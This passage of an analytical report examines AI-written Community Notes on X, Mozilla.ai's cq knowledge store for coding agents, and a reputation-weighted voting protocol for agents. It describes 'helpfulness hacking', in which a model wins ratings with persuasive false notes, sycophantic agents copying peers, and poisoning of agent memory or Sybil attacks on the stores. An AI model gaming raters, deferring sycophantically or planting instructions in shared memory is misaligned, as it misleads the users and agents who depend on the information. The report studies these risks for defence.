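| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

In the first two rows, people and AI writers mostly wrote notes on different posts. AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post, including spam that few others see. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, but about two thirds of the human notes came before the AI note. The human notes also received more ratings, with a median of 51 compared with 22 for the AI notes.

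To make a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a post, and reran the scoring model. The AI notes then scored slightly higher on average (0.21 versus 0.18). About 2.4% of AI notes and 1.9% of human notes would have appeared, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters seem to find the AI notes at least as good as human notes, but probably not twice as good, which is what R Street's figures might suggest.

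The advantage also varied with raters' political leanings. On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, while the difference was only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. Part of the reason may be that AI notes cited Reuters, the BBC and Snopes much more often than human notes did, but Li and Bakker did not test this.

Notes by the early AI writers did not reach a verdict much faster than human notes. R Street found a median wait of 6.0 hours after creation for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes. The Community Writer seems to have sped up the writing itself. On posts where both it and someone else proposed a note, its note came first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted.

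Speed matters because a note can only affect what happens after it appears. Slaughter and colleagues, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that reposts fell by 46% once a post had a note. If a post has already received half the reposts it would get without a note, the total falls by only 23%. Miller and colleagues also cite Chuai and colleagues, who estimated that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly double the odds that the author deletes the post. Both studies first appeared before X admitted AI writers, so these are effects of notes written by people.

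### Agreement between camps and the truth

Agreement between people on the left and right is good evidence when the most likely mistake is partisan, because the two sides seldom make the same partisan mistake. It is much weaker evidence when both sides depend on the same source. A note that cited the storage service's help page for the 500 MB limit would be wrong, even though it would look well sourced to everyone.

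Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in *JAMA* in which Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But people wrote those notes, and vaccines are a subject with plenty of authoritative sources. The newer studies of AI notes mostly measure ratings rather than accuracy.

Ratings also reflect tone. Raters can attach tags to explain their votes, and Li and Bakker compared the tags from raters who found fault with AI or human notes on the same posts. These raters tagged AI notes as argumentative or biased less often than human notes (15.4% versus 22.3%), but as incorrect about equally often (24.0% versus 22.6%).

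Li, De and colleagues warned in their proposal that a model that learns to win high ratings may learn to write false notes that are persuasive and sound neutral, a risk they call "helpfulness hacking". One of the Community Writer's two writing models has now learned from what raters had found helpful, and ClaimOpinion picks the best of up to three drafts from each model. Both steps favour appeal over accuracy if the two conflict.

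To address this, Li, De and colleagues suggest having one AI system attack a note and another defend it, so that the rater judges an argument instead of a polished paragraph. The Community Writer also has a model compare screenshots of posts that contain images or video with screenshots of the cited sources. If a note says that a photo is old, for example, the source has to contain the same photo. This checks the evidence, but only for claims about images or video.

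Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", citing the growing number of these notes. That growth doesn't show that the notes are accurate, because an AI writer that had learned to please raters would also produce a growing number of approved notes.

AI writers also correct posts that don't need correcting. In R Street's data, half of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes carried the tag "note not needed", compared with 42% for human notes. In one case, an AI writer correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke.

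Errors may also become more alike, because a mistake by Grok can reach both Grokipedia and the writer of half the visible notes. Human-written notes are not fully independent of Grok either, since 2.6% of those in Li and Bakker's sample linked to its X account.

### Too few raters, and raters who organise

R Street found that most notes had no verdict, with 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes still waiting for more ratings. Some had plenty of ratings but, like note A, got too much of their support from one side. Requiring support from both sides keeps out partisan notes, but also accurate ones on subjects where one side rejects the facts.

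Other notes lacked raters. R Street estimates that 6,193 more AI notes would have appeared if raters had cleared a backlog of 7,040. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the neglected notes are as good as those that received a verdict. Raters can skip notes, and they may well skip the weak ones.

Li, De and colleagues foresaw that AI writers could overwhelm the volunteers, and the quotas and the deletion model are partly a response to that risk. They seem to help, since the Community Writer produced 52% of the helpful notes in June while using 22% of the ratings. But its deletion model may remove a note after three ratings even if raters would have come to favor it after ten.

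X has also tried having people and Grok write notes together through Collaborative Notes, which began in February 2026. Grok drafts a note and revises it as people rate it and suggest changes. De and colleagues found that the revisions made notes more helpful, but only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters, compared with 23 for human notes, and most people who rated a first version didn't return for the second. Participants were more politically polarised than other raters.

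A small pool of raters is easier to manipulate. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes how a conspiracy account called Shadow of Ezra posted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. A note refuting it reached helpful status in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note "not helpful", and the note lost its helpful status about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal worked, but the Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals by Shadow of Ezra's channel and one other.

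In the earlier example, ten more right-leaning raters could push note B below the threshold by marking it "not helpful". Its average on the right would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and its note term from 0.5 to 0.3. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that the model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology. They propose a version that also accounts for rater quality.

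Li, De and colleagues would rather start by checking that each rating account belongs to a different person. They also recommend limiting any one account's influence and using software to detect coordinated voting, measures they say Community Notes systems already use. None of these measures would easily stop real people who sincerely agree with the channel that sent them.

### What outsiders can check

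X publishes the scoring code and the data behind it so that anyone can audit the results. The data include the notes, the individual ratings, each note's status changes, and whether each contributor may write notes. De and colleagues ran the first phase of the official scoring code on the programme's entire history in less than a day. R Street identified AI accounts by a label in the enrolment records. Other researchers have replayed 1,670 notes through a voting protocol for AI agents. DiResta and Robertson could not have done anything similar with Grokipedia, where they needed an old copy of the log to discover that the log had changed.

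Public criticism of slow notes led X to announce a trial of a new scoring method in November 2025, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

X has also released the Community Writer's code, its prompts and a list of the accounts it has used, so outsiders can see how many of the visible notes come from X itself. For other AI writers, the public sees only a pseudonym, though X can trace whoever runs them because each account needs a verified email address and phone number. In autumn 2025 the most prolific contributor was an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle, with 1,143 notes in eleven weeks, according to *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025). Someone whose post received a false note from this bot could look up every rating that put the note there,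 but not the name of the person responsible for the bot.

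## cq, a shared knowledge store for coding agents

cq is an open-source system in which coding agents record the faults they run into, so that other agents can look up a solution instead of working it out again. Mozilla.ai, a company that belongs mostly to the Mozilla Foundation, introduced it in late March 2026 and had added a hosted service, cq exchange, by late May. Community Notes raters judge a note by reading it, but agents using cq are supposed to judge an entry by trying it.

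Mozilla.ai presents cq as an agent version of Stack Overflow, the website where programmers answer one another's questions. According to the launch post, *cq*, Stack Overflow received over 200,000 questions a month at its peak in 2014 and 3,862 in December 2025, and the decline began around the time ChatGPT appeared. But a model's training data goes out of date, and most agents forget what they learned when a session ends.

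### The life of a knowledge unit

Mozilla.ai calls each entry a knowledge unit. Its standard example involves the payments company Stripe. A web server normally answers a request with a status code, such as 200 for success or 429 for too many requests. According to the sample unit in *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026), the design proposal for cq, one version of Stripe's interface returns 200 even when it rejects a request for exceeding the limit, and puts the error in the response body. A program that checks only the status code would treat the failed request as a success.

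Suppose an agent discovers this after several failed attempts. It calls a tool named `propose`, which saves a unit with a confidence of 0.5. A second agent with access to the same store has to connect a shop to Stripe, so it calls `query` before writing any code and finds the unit. If the advice proves correct, the agent calls `confirm` and the confidence rises. Otherwise it calls `flag` to mark the unit as stale, incorrect or a duplicate. If Stripe later changes its interface, a new unit can supersede the old one.

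Agents don't always notice that they have learned something useful, so a developer can run `/cq:reflect` at the end of a session. The agent then reviews its errors and dead ends and suggests units for approval.

Mozilla.ai's *Schema* (version 0.3.1) defines the format:

| Part of a unit | Contents | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Insight | What happened, why it matters and what to do | Yes |
| Domains | 1 to 16 topic tags | Yes |
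| Context | Programming languages, frameworks and pattern | No |
| Evidence | Confidence, number of confirmations, dates of first observation and last confirmation | No |
| Creator | An identifier for the agent or user | No |
| Flags | Reason and time | No |
| Replacement | ID of the unit that supersedes this one | No |

The "evidence" part has no place for the failed request or the server's response. An agent could paste them into the explanation, but nothing requires it to. The format also lacks a standard field for the sources or earlier units behind a claim, so a reader usually can't trace how the claim was derived. Someone who flags a unit can give a reason, but the server never passes that reason on to agents that query it.

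Topic tags count for 55% of a unit's relevance in a search, and language, framework and pattern for 15% each. A search for "api", "payments" and "stripe" and Wilson's sample unit have four different tags between them and share two, so the topic score is 2/4. This contributes 0.275, and a matching language raises the total to 0.425. Confidence is not part of this formula, so a doubtful unit can score higher than a well-confirmed one.

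After $k$ confirmations and $m$ flags, a unit's confidence is

$$c=0.5+0.1k-0.15m$$

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1 at every step. Two confirmations raise a new unit to 0.7, and one flag then lowers it to 0.55. Mozilla.ai distributes these constants in a software package, *cq-schema*, for other programs to use.

Wilson's sample unit has a confidence of 0.94, with 847 confirmations from 312 organisations. The released rule can't produce 0.94, because it changes confidence in steps of 0.05 and raises it to 1 after five confirmations without a flag. The counts are evidently illustrative too, since the unit's first observation is dated January 2025, more than a year before Mozilla.ai started building cq.

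### From private notes to a public commons

cq's design has three tiers. The local store belongs to one agent or user, the organisation's store is open to colleagues' agents, and the global commons is for everyone. Wilson calls a unit's promotion from one tier to the next "graduation", and a person has to approve it. Companies would send units through their own reviewers first, while individuals could nominate theirs directly to the commons.

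A nomination leaves the original unit in place. Reviewers of the commons could accept the nominated copy, reject it, or combine it with others. In Wilson's example, three companies separately report that payment providers sometimes send the same notification more than once, and a reviewer combines their reports into one general rule. The record would show which nominations contributed to the rule. If someone later flagged or replaced the public rule, the companies would hear about it and could recheck their own versions.

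Before a unit goes public, the agent removes details that identify the company. Wilson describes a financial firm whose agents learn that an internal risk-scoring service needs a timeout of 15 seconds during batch processing, not the documented 5. Twelve agents in four teams confirm this. In the public version, this becomes advice that internal services running batch operations may need three times the documented timeout at peak times. The twelve confirmations support the claim about the original service, but nobody has tested the general claim on any other service, and outsiders can't inspect the original case.

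Human review would not fix this. Wilson writes that reviewers provide "legitimacy" but "not verification of the underlying observation", because they can't reproduce the conditions in which the agent was working. Reviewers can judge whether a unit looks correct, safe and generally useful.

The review also comes later than the proposal suggests. Wilson says that local data stays on the machine unless someone explicitly promotes it. But according to Mozilla.ai's *Introduction*, once a developer has connected a remote store, the plugin automatically sends local units there at startup. The text has therefore left the machine before a reviewer decides whether other agents can see it.

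### What exists so far

heise's *Mozilla cq* described the launch version as an early proof of concept, and Mozilla.ai still labels the software 0.x and warns of breaking changes. Developers can use the local store or run a shared server for their team. The hosted service also gives each user a private space, where the user accepts or rejects units that their agents have proposed.

Any agent can search the public commons, but at the exchange's launch only Mozilla.ai could add units, according to the announcement, *cq exchange*. Trust in the commons therefore depends mainly on Mozilla.ai's authority as curator, despite the launch post's promise that "Knowledge earns trust through use, not authority."

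| | Released | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Public commons | Units chosen by Mozilla.ai | Nominations from outsiders, with human review |
| Confidence | The same amount for every confirmation | More weight for confirmations from different organisations |
| Old claims | Flags and links to replacements | Confidence falls after 90 days without a confirmation |
| Identity | GitHub or Google login on the exchange | Credentials that link an agent to the organisation that deployed it |
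| Reputation | No field in the format | A score that rises with independent confirmations |
| Approvals | A review record, in which the reviewer's name is optional | A history of every approval, attached to the unit |

The proposed identity, reputation and safeguards make up what Wilson calls the trust layer. Contributors would build a reputation when agents elsewhere confirmed their units. Software would look for anyone who supplied a disproportionate share of the entries, and filters would check for harmful content and planted instructions. Wilson considered making contributors stake money on their claims but wants this to count for less than confirmations and human review, because rich companies could "pay to pollute".

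Mozilla.ai's *Architecture* adds that reputation should help trace contributors but never earn them a lighter review. It would also give three confirmations from three organisations more weight than 800 from two. It describes each confirmation as including the agent's model family, but in the released format a confirmation contains only the unit's ID. It therefore records neither the model nor the organisation, though the server may know which account sent it.

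Mozilla.ai's launch materials and documentation don't give figures for how many units agents have looked up or confirmed, or how many of those units were wrong. The available numbers measure only interest in the project. Over 1,100 people had starred it on GitHub by the exchange's launch, and in May beam's *mozilla-ai/cq* listed 49 copies of the code and seven contributors. In June, InfoQ (2026) reported that Stack Overflow had launched a competing service for agents.

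### When successful use is evidence

Successful use can be very good evidence for a technical claim. If an agent gets an error, applies a unit's fix and sees the error disappear, that supports the unit, because the error would probably have remained if the unit were wrong. In the earlier example, an agent that had tried to upload a 60 MB file would have learned more about the limit than it could from the help page.

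Peter Wilson, posting as peteski22, described a good case of confirmation in *Show HN*, the launch thread on the forum Hacker News. Claude Code had used outdated versions of GitHub's automation components, and after Wilson pointed this out, it proposed a unit about it. Later, in a different project, an agent running on an OpenAI model found the unit, looked up the current versions on GitHub and confirmed the unit. This confirmation deserves weight because the second agent used a different model and checked the facts at their source.

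The Stripe unit is harder to confirm through use. It tells agents to check the body of every response for an error before treating the request as successful. Code that does this will work even if Stripe returns the correct status code, so a successful integration has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Only an agent that exceeded the limit and looked at the response would have tested the claim. If Stripe corrected the behaviour, agents that hadn't tested the claim could keep confirming the unit, and the planned 90-day decay would never begin.

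cq directs agents to search both when they meet an error and when they start a task. A fix found after an error has a before and after to compare, while advice followed from the start usually doesn't. A confirmation adds 0.1 either way.

An agent can cause harm without detecting it. Mozilla.ai's *First Line of Defense for cq* gives the example of an agent that fixes a memory leak by removing a loop that seems redundant. The application runs faster, but the loop also checked incoming data, and without that check attackers can inject commands into the database. Other agents would still confirm the fix if they measured only speed and memory.

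Even if some agents noticed the hole, the unit could keep its good score. On average, confidence rises as long as fewer than 40% of reports are flags. If every third report is a flag, a new unit reaches 0.7 after twelve reports. This scoring may be reasonable for a fix that works only on some systems, but it is too lenient for a security hole, where one correct flag should outweigh any number of successful runs.

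An agent's success with one option also doesn't show that the option is better than the alternatives. Wilson worries that a company might push the advice "Always use our API" into the commons. If the API works, agents that follow the advice will succeed and can honestly confirm it, even though a competitor's API might be cheaper or safer.

Confirmations also need to be independent. Three of them raise a new unit to 0.8, whether they come from three separate tests or from copies of one model that would have accepted the claim whether or not it was true. Counting organisations would only partly help, because 312 organisations may all use the same model and make the same errors.

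### The objections at launch

Many objections in the Hacker News thread concerned the future public commons. The user raphman imagined a bot telling other agents to download the latest version of a common tool from an attacker's website. Deliberately storing such an instruction would be a form of memory poisoning. Another user, NitpickLawyer, had decided against hosting a similar marketplace because a request to install a harmful library looks much like a request to install a useful one.

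Raphman also pointed out that people rarely spend years earning trust on Stack Overflow to abuse it, whereas a network of bots could earn trust quickly by submitting trivial but correct units. Under the present rule, the bots would not need a good record. Five false confirmations would raise a new unit to the maximum score, and four false flags would lower the score of a unit with 847 confirmations from 1 to 0.4.

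The user perfmode cited a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation score shared by everyone can withstand fake identities. He suggested that each agent should calculate trust starting from the people its user already trusts. Another commenter replied that an attacker could first earn that trust by doing helpful work.

The commenter popey, whose employer, Tessl, also builds tools for coding agents, made the most basic objection. He argued that cq treats "an agent used this and didn't obviously break" as if it meant "this is correct". The Stripe example supports his argument. Testing each claim in an isolated container, one proposed remedy, would work for simple faults but would miss the security hole unless someone thought to test for it.

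In his opening post, Wilson had named human review as the safeguard for teams and left the "bigger, complex problems" of privacy and governance for later. His proposal, already public at launch, contained the plans for identities, diverse confirmations and detection of unusual activity. The developers next responded about six weeks later, in a post reproduced by HN Showcase, where they acknowledged that security and trust had been among the main concerns in the thread.

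Mozilla.ai developed the VIBE✓ check with Lauren Mushro, who works on responsible AI at the Bank of Montreal. When a developer runs `/cq:reflect`, VIBE✓ looks for exposed information, unintended effects, blind spots and unusual cases in each suggested unit. It labels the unit clean, a soft concern or a hard finding, and offers a rewrite for hard findings. The developer then decides whether to approve the unit.

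VIBE✓ is most useful against leaks of passwords and personal data. It doesn't test whether a claim is true, and an attacker who controls both the agent and the approval can ignore its warnings. Mozilla.ai concedes that developers tend to trust automated decisions and may approve units with little scrutiny near a deadline. It also says VIBE✓ can't replace automatic protections on the server.

Wilson wants accountability to rest with the people and organisations that deploy agents. But the proposed contributor agreement would free them from liability for what other agents do with the units they contribute, much as people who answer questions on Stack Overflow aren't liable when someone copies their faulty code. Contributors also couldn't revoke the licence for a unit once it was in the public commons. If a shop's agent copied the fix with the security hole, the shop could find out who had proposed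 and approved it, but would probably bear the loss itself.

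## The deliberative curation protocol, in which agents vote

Deliberative curation is a proposed set of rules under which AI agents vote on the claims in a shared store. In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) adapted ideas from Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and Community Notes to agents, which may forget everything between sessions, often share a model, and tend to side with whoever seems to have authority. A vote counts for more if the agent has a good record, whereas in cq every confirmation raises a claim's score by the same amount.

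Part of the protocol runs in AIngram, an open-source knowledge base that notifies agents about new claims on subjects they follow. *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (Johnson, 2026) tested these notifications on 1,000 made-up entries. AIngram normally announces only entries that have passed review. Without that filter, 40 of 189 notifications would have been about entries that had not passed review.

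### From proposal to retraction

A claim is always in one of six states:

| State | Meaning | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | An agent has submitted the claim | Acceptance if nobody objects, or a review |
| Under review | Reviewers are discussing it or voting | Acceptance, retraction or arbitration |
| Active | The store presents it as accepted | A dispute or a replacement |
| Disputed | A trusted agent has challenged it | Return to active, or retraction |
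| Superseded | A newer claim has replaced it | Nothing |
| Retracted | The store has withdrawn it | Resubmission with new evidence or a real revision |

Suppose agent A submits its summary that a storage service accepts files of up to 500 MB. The claim becomes active if no established agent objects within about three hours, or perhaps six on a sensitive subject. Johnson expects most claims to pass this way, much as Wikipedia edits stand until someone challenges them. Helpfully, agents that approve everything have no influence, because nobody asks for approval. But silence can mean that nobody checked, and an agent that looked only at the help page would have no reason to object to A's summary.

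If an agent does object, the claim goes to a formal vote. Reviewers can first discuss it for a limited time, during which nobody may vote. Each then votes +1, 0 or −1 and picks a reason from a fixed list, such as "well-sourced" or "inaccurate". The votes stay hidden until the deadline. The software can withhold them or use a commit-reveal scheme, in which each reviewer first submits a hash, a short code computed from the vote and a random string. Nobody can read the vote from the hash, and if a reviewer later reveals a different vote, it won't match the hash.

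Johnson puts discussion before the vote partly because of the discursive dilemma, a problem that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed in 2002. Majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another even when every voter is consistent. Suppose a store should accept a claim only if it is both accurate and well sourced:

| | Accurate? | Well sourced? | Accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
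| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority thinks the claim meets each condition, yet a majority rejects it. Discussion may help, for instance if reviewer 2 shows the others that the source is bad, but the reviewers may still disagree. Under the protocol, they submit only the last column and a reason, so the record would show a plain rejection and nobody would notice the contradiction.

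If the vote is too close, an experienced agent or a panel of them acts as arbiter. The arbiter judges whether the discussion was fair and whether anyone coordinated votes, but does not judge the claim itself. This works if the process was unfair, but if it was fair and the reviewers were divided, it is unclear how the arbiter should decide. If someone contests the arbiter's decision, the software freezes the claim and a human administrator takes over.

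Trusted agents can also dispute a claim that is already active. A new panel then reviews it, and retracting it takes more votes than accepting it did. An agent gains reputation if it wins a dispute and is penalized if it loses. To prevent endless challenges, the software freezes a claim in its current state after a fixed number of disputes and flags it for an administrator. A group of trusted agents could abuse this limit by using up a false claim's disputes with weak objections.

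Retracting a claim changes only that claim's state. The protocol has no step for rechecking the claims that other agents derived from it, so B's script and C's instructions would keep the 500 MB figure.

### How much a vote counts

An agent's own record determines its local reputation, for which Johnson uses a formula by Jøsang and Ismail from 2002:

$$r=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

The number *a* goes up by one with every good outcome, such as an accepted contribution or a vote on the winning side, and *b* goes up with every bad one. Both start at 1, so a new agent has a reputation of 0.5. After eight good outcomes and two bad ones, it has 9/12, or 0.75. (The formula gives the average of a Beta distribution, hence the name Beta reputation.)

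Old evidence counts for less over time. While an agent is inactive, both numbers shrink by the same percentage, which leaves its reputation unchanged but lets new outcomes change it more. At the simulation's rate of 1% per round, the agent above would still have a reputation of 0.75 after 100 inactive rounds. One bad outcome would then lower it to 0.61, compared with 0.69 if the agent had stayed active.

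The second ingredient is EigenTrust, a method that Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for networks in which computers share files directly. It takes into account who trusts an agent, and how much others trust them in turn. Let $s_{ij}$ be agent *i*'s score for agent *j*, based on the reviews in which both took part. EigenTrust sets negative scores to zero and turns the rest into shares:

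$$C_{ij}=\frac{\max(s_{ij},0)}{\sum_m \max(s_{im},0)}$$

If an agent's scores for three others are 3, 1 and −2, the shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Every agent then passes on its trust in those shares, again and again, until the totals settle:

$$t^{(k+1)}=(1-\epsilon)\,C^{T}t^{(k)}+\epsilon\,p$$

Here *t* lists how much trust each agent has, and *p* divides a fixed amount among agents that an administrator has endorsed. A fraction $\epsilon$ of all trust comes from that list in every round. The weight of agent *i*'s vote combines both measures, within a minimum and a maximum:

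$$w_i=\gamma r_i+(1-\gamma)t_i$$

The two parts are on very different scales. The values in *t* add up to 1, so among 100 agents the average is 0.01, while reputations start at 0.5. Unless the software rescales *t*, EigenTrust will hardly affect who wins a vote.

Finally, the software multiplies each vote by its weight and adds up the results. In the simulation, a claim needed at least three reviewers and a sum of 0.6 to become active, and a sum of −0.3 or lower meant retraction. Suppose three reviewers with a weight of 0.3 each approve a claim, and two with weights of 0.9 and 0.8 reject it:

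$$V=3\times 0.3-0.9-0.8=-0.8$$

A simple majority would accept the claim by three votes to two, but the weighted vote rejects it. That is an improvement if the two agents with more weight are better at spotting errors, but it may not be if they gained that weight by siding with earlier majorities.

Because the thresholds are fixed sums, a larger panel can pass a claim with a smaller share of its votes. If five reviewers, each with a weight of 0.5, split three to two in favor, the sum is 0.5 and the claim goes to arbitration. If twenty such reviewers split eleven to nine, the sum is 1 and the claim passes, although a smaller share of them approved it.

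### Fake identities

In a Sybil attack, one operator creates many accounts to gain influence. The protocol gives newcomers the minimum weight and doesn't let them review until they have a record. EigenTrust adds some protection, because fake accounts that praise only one another receive no trust from outside the group. Cheng and Friedman's proof, which a commenter cited against cq, applies to scores that treat all identities alike. EigenTrust avoids the problem by starting from endorsed agents, but an administrator has to choose those agents.

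This defence has a gap when an agent has no positive scores for anyone, because the formula then spreads that agent's trust evenly over all accounts. If nine tenths of the accounts were fake, an endorsed agent that had not yet reviewed anything would give them nine tenths of its trust.

Johnson concedes that creating an agent costs almost nothing and that enough fakes could outvote legitimate reviewers. With a minimum weight of 0.05, forty fakes would have a combined weight of 2, more than the two heavyweights in the example above. This calculation counts newcomers' votes, as Johnson's argument does, even though the rules bar newcomers from reviewing. This rule only delays a patient attacker, whose accounts can submit trivial true claims until they qualify. Johnson recommends charging operators for registration, limiting how fast they can add accounts, and looking for suspicious patterns.

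### Sanctions for agents that may not remember them

An agent without memory may not know that it ever broke a rule, so a suspension may not improve its behavior as it might a human editor's. The protocol's sanctions therefore work mainly by limiting what an agent can do. They escalate from warnings to activity limits, suspended privileges and finally a ban, and the software enforces them even if the agent doesn't remember why. Agents and their operators can look up an agent's status. At higher sanction levels, the software also notifies the operator, who can pause the agent and repair it.

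Some agents misbehave because of a bug. Random errors suggest a malfunction, while errors that consistently favour bad claims suggest an attack. The protocol quarantines broken agents, so their votes count for less and their contributions go to the back of the queue. If the operator doesn't fix the agent in time, the normal sanctions begin. An operator can still evade a ban by registering a new agent, which starts with no reputation and no penalties.

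### What the simulation measured

Johnson tested the voting rules in a simulation with 100 agents and 1,000 claims, running it 30 times for each of two populations. The agents were simple programs with fixed behaviour, not language models. Honest agents voted according to a claim's true quality, lazy ones approved everything, malicious ones manipulated votes, and broken ones failed at random. Strategic agents exploited the rules, sycophants agreed with the voter who had the highest reputation, and adaptive agents built up trust before abusing it. Honest agents made up 40% of the "moderate adversity" population and 25% of the "high adversity" population.

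Each claim had a quality score between 0 and 1, and claims that scored 0.7 or more counted as good. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are good, and recall is the share of good claims that the store accepts.

| Rule | Precision, moderate | Precision, high | Recall, moderate | Recall, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 0.826 | 0.807 | 0.994 | 0.973 |
| Same, without discussion | 0.825 | 0.803 | 0.994 | 0.973 |
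| Same, without reputation | 0.794 | 0.738 | 0.971 | 0.906 |
| Same, with visible votes | 0.744 | 0.721 | 0.996 | 0.983 |
| Majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 | 0.971 | 0.903 |
| Single curator | 0.690 | 0.621 | 0.844 | 0.771 |
| Accept everything | 0.509 | 0.430 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Under moderate adversity, about half the claims were good, so the protocol let in roughly 105 substandard claims per run, while majority vote let in about 130. The protocol's advantage was larger under high adversity, and reputation accounts for nearly all of it.

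Hiding reviewers' votes from one another mattered most. When votes were visible, precision fell by 8.2 points under moderate adversity and 8.6 under high, which made the protocol perform worse than plain majority voting. Some of this effect follows from the set-up, since Johnson programmed the sycophants to copy the most reputable voter and hidden votes gave them nobody to copy. The simulation shows how much harm sycophants can do if they exist in these numbers, but not how many real agents behave that way.

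Discussion made no significant difference, even though the simulation modeled it as a boost to the accuracy of the agents that took part. The simulation does not show how real agents would argue.

Sanctions made no difference because, according to Johnson, no agent broke enough rules to trigger them. Yet Johnson also reports that between 3 and 7% of honest and broken agents received serious sanctions by mistake. These statements can't both be right, and the sanctions remain untested.

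The simulation also left out arbitration and acceptance without objection, the route Johnson expects most claims to take. Johnson describes the protocol as giving up a little precision in good conditions for more resilience in bad ones, but the simulation didn't include good conditions, since at least 60% of the agents in every run were something other than honest.

### Votes on real notes

Johnson also replayed 202,315 human ratings of 1,670 Community Notes through the protocol. Its verdicts matched X's in 98.9% of cases, compared with 99.1% for a simple majority. The protocol matched X's verdicts slightly more often than the majority did on notes with 5 to 15 ratings (99.5% versus 98.0%, a difference of about three notes), but less often on notes with more than 200 (95.0% versus 98.2%, about seven notes). Johnson argues that reputation helps when there are few ratings but hurts when there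 are plenty.

The sample contained only notes that X had classed as helpful or not helpful, about half of each. It left out undecided notes, which make up most of the total and include those that one political camp likes and the other rejects. X's scoring model and a simple majority vote differ most on such notes, so the 99.1% figure probably overstates how well majority voting works. The replay also measured agreement with X's verdicts, not whether the notes were true.

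### Reputation without truth

A store built on this protocol would have no quality scores, so it would have to judge agents by whether they agreed with the outcome. Suppose a reviewer with a reputation of 0.75 uploads a 60 MB file, sees it fail and votes against the 500 MB claim. The other reviewers read the help page and approve the claim. The first reviewer's reputation falls to 0.69 and the others' reputations rise, even though they were wrong. A successful dispute could later reverse these changes, but the first reviewer is now less trusted, and only trusted agents may file one.

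Johnson argues that honest agents will gain influence over time because their votes match the outcomes more often. This assumes that honest agents already hold most of the voting weight, which is what the reputation system is meant to produce. Johnson admits that the argument is circular and claims only that an honest majority will tend to stay in charge. The same reasoning implies that a dishonest majority would also tend to stay in charge. The protocol still worked in the simulation with only 25% honest agents, probably because the other 75% did not vote the same way.

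Even then, about one accepted claim in five fell below the quality bar. Some of these would still be partly useful, since a claim scoring 0.65 counted as a failure. Stricter thresholds could raise precision while rejecting more good claims, but Johnson didn't test any.

None of the seven agent types represents honest reviewers who all make the same mistake. Shared mistakes may be the most common reason votes among language models go wrong.

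### Why juries need independent judges

The usual argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each judge is right more often than not and their errors are independent, a majority is more reliable than any one judge, and larger juries do better. When each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 84% of the time with five judges and 95% with fifteen. If the judges always make the same mistakes, fifteen are no better than one. If five judges vote together on half the questions and independently on the rest, their majority is right about 77% of the time.

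Language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* compared hundreds of models and found that two models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Better models may therefore catch fewer of one another's mistakes, even if they make fewer themselves.

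Voting helps less when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote didn't always select it.

Forecasts have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, it gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. If *n* forecasters have equally large errors with a correlation of $\rho$, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

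$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1 independent forecasters, but the three models are equivalent to only 1.2. Adding more models like them would never raise the total above 1.3.

Agreement between models from different companies is thus weaker evidence than it looks. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models were often confident in the same wrong answers, though with only 46 shared questions the overlap could be due to chance. Johnson hopes that open participation will attract reviewers with different models but doesn't require a mix of models. The protocol would work best if it required at least some reviewers to test a claim or consult a different source, because a different model that reads the same help page will probably make the same mistake.

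### Yielding to the majority

Agents can also lose their independence by deferring to others. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models usually kept their own answer, but on average they switched to the wrong one in 13.3% of trials, or 6.7% if they reasoned step by step first. A reviewer that defers in this way adds a vote but no new evidence.

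The models gave in more often when they shared a label with their peers, such as "Group Blue" or the name of a model family (16.7%), than when the labels differed (7.6%). In Solomon Asch's experiments with people, one ally who gave the right answer reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. For the models, an ally from the majority's own group made no difference. If the majority shared the model's label and the correct ally didn't, conformity rose to 21.4%. A mixed panel may therefore work better if reviewers can't see which model the others run on. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of these effects.

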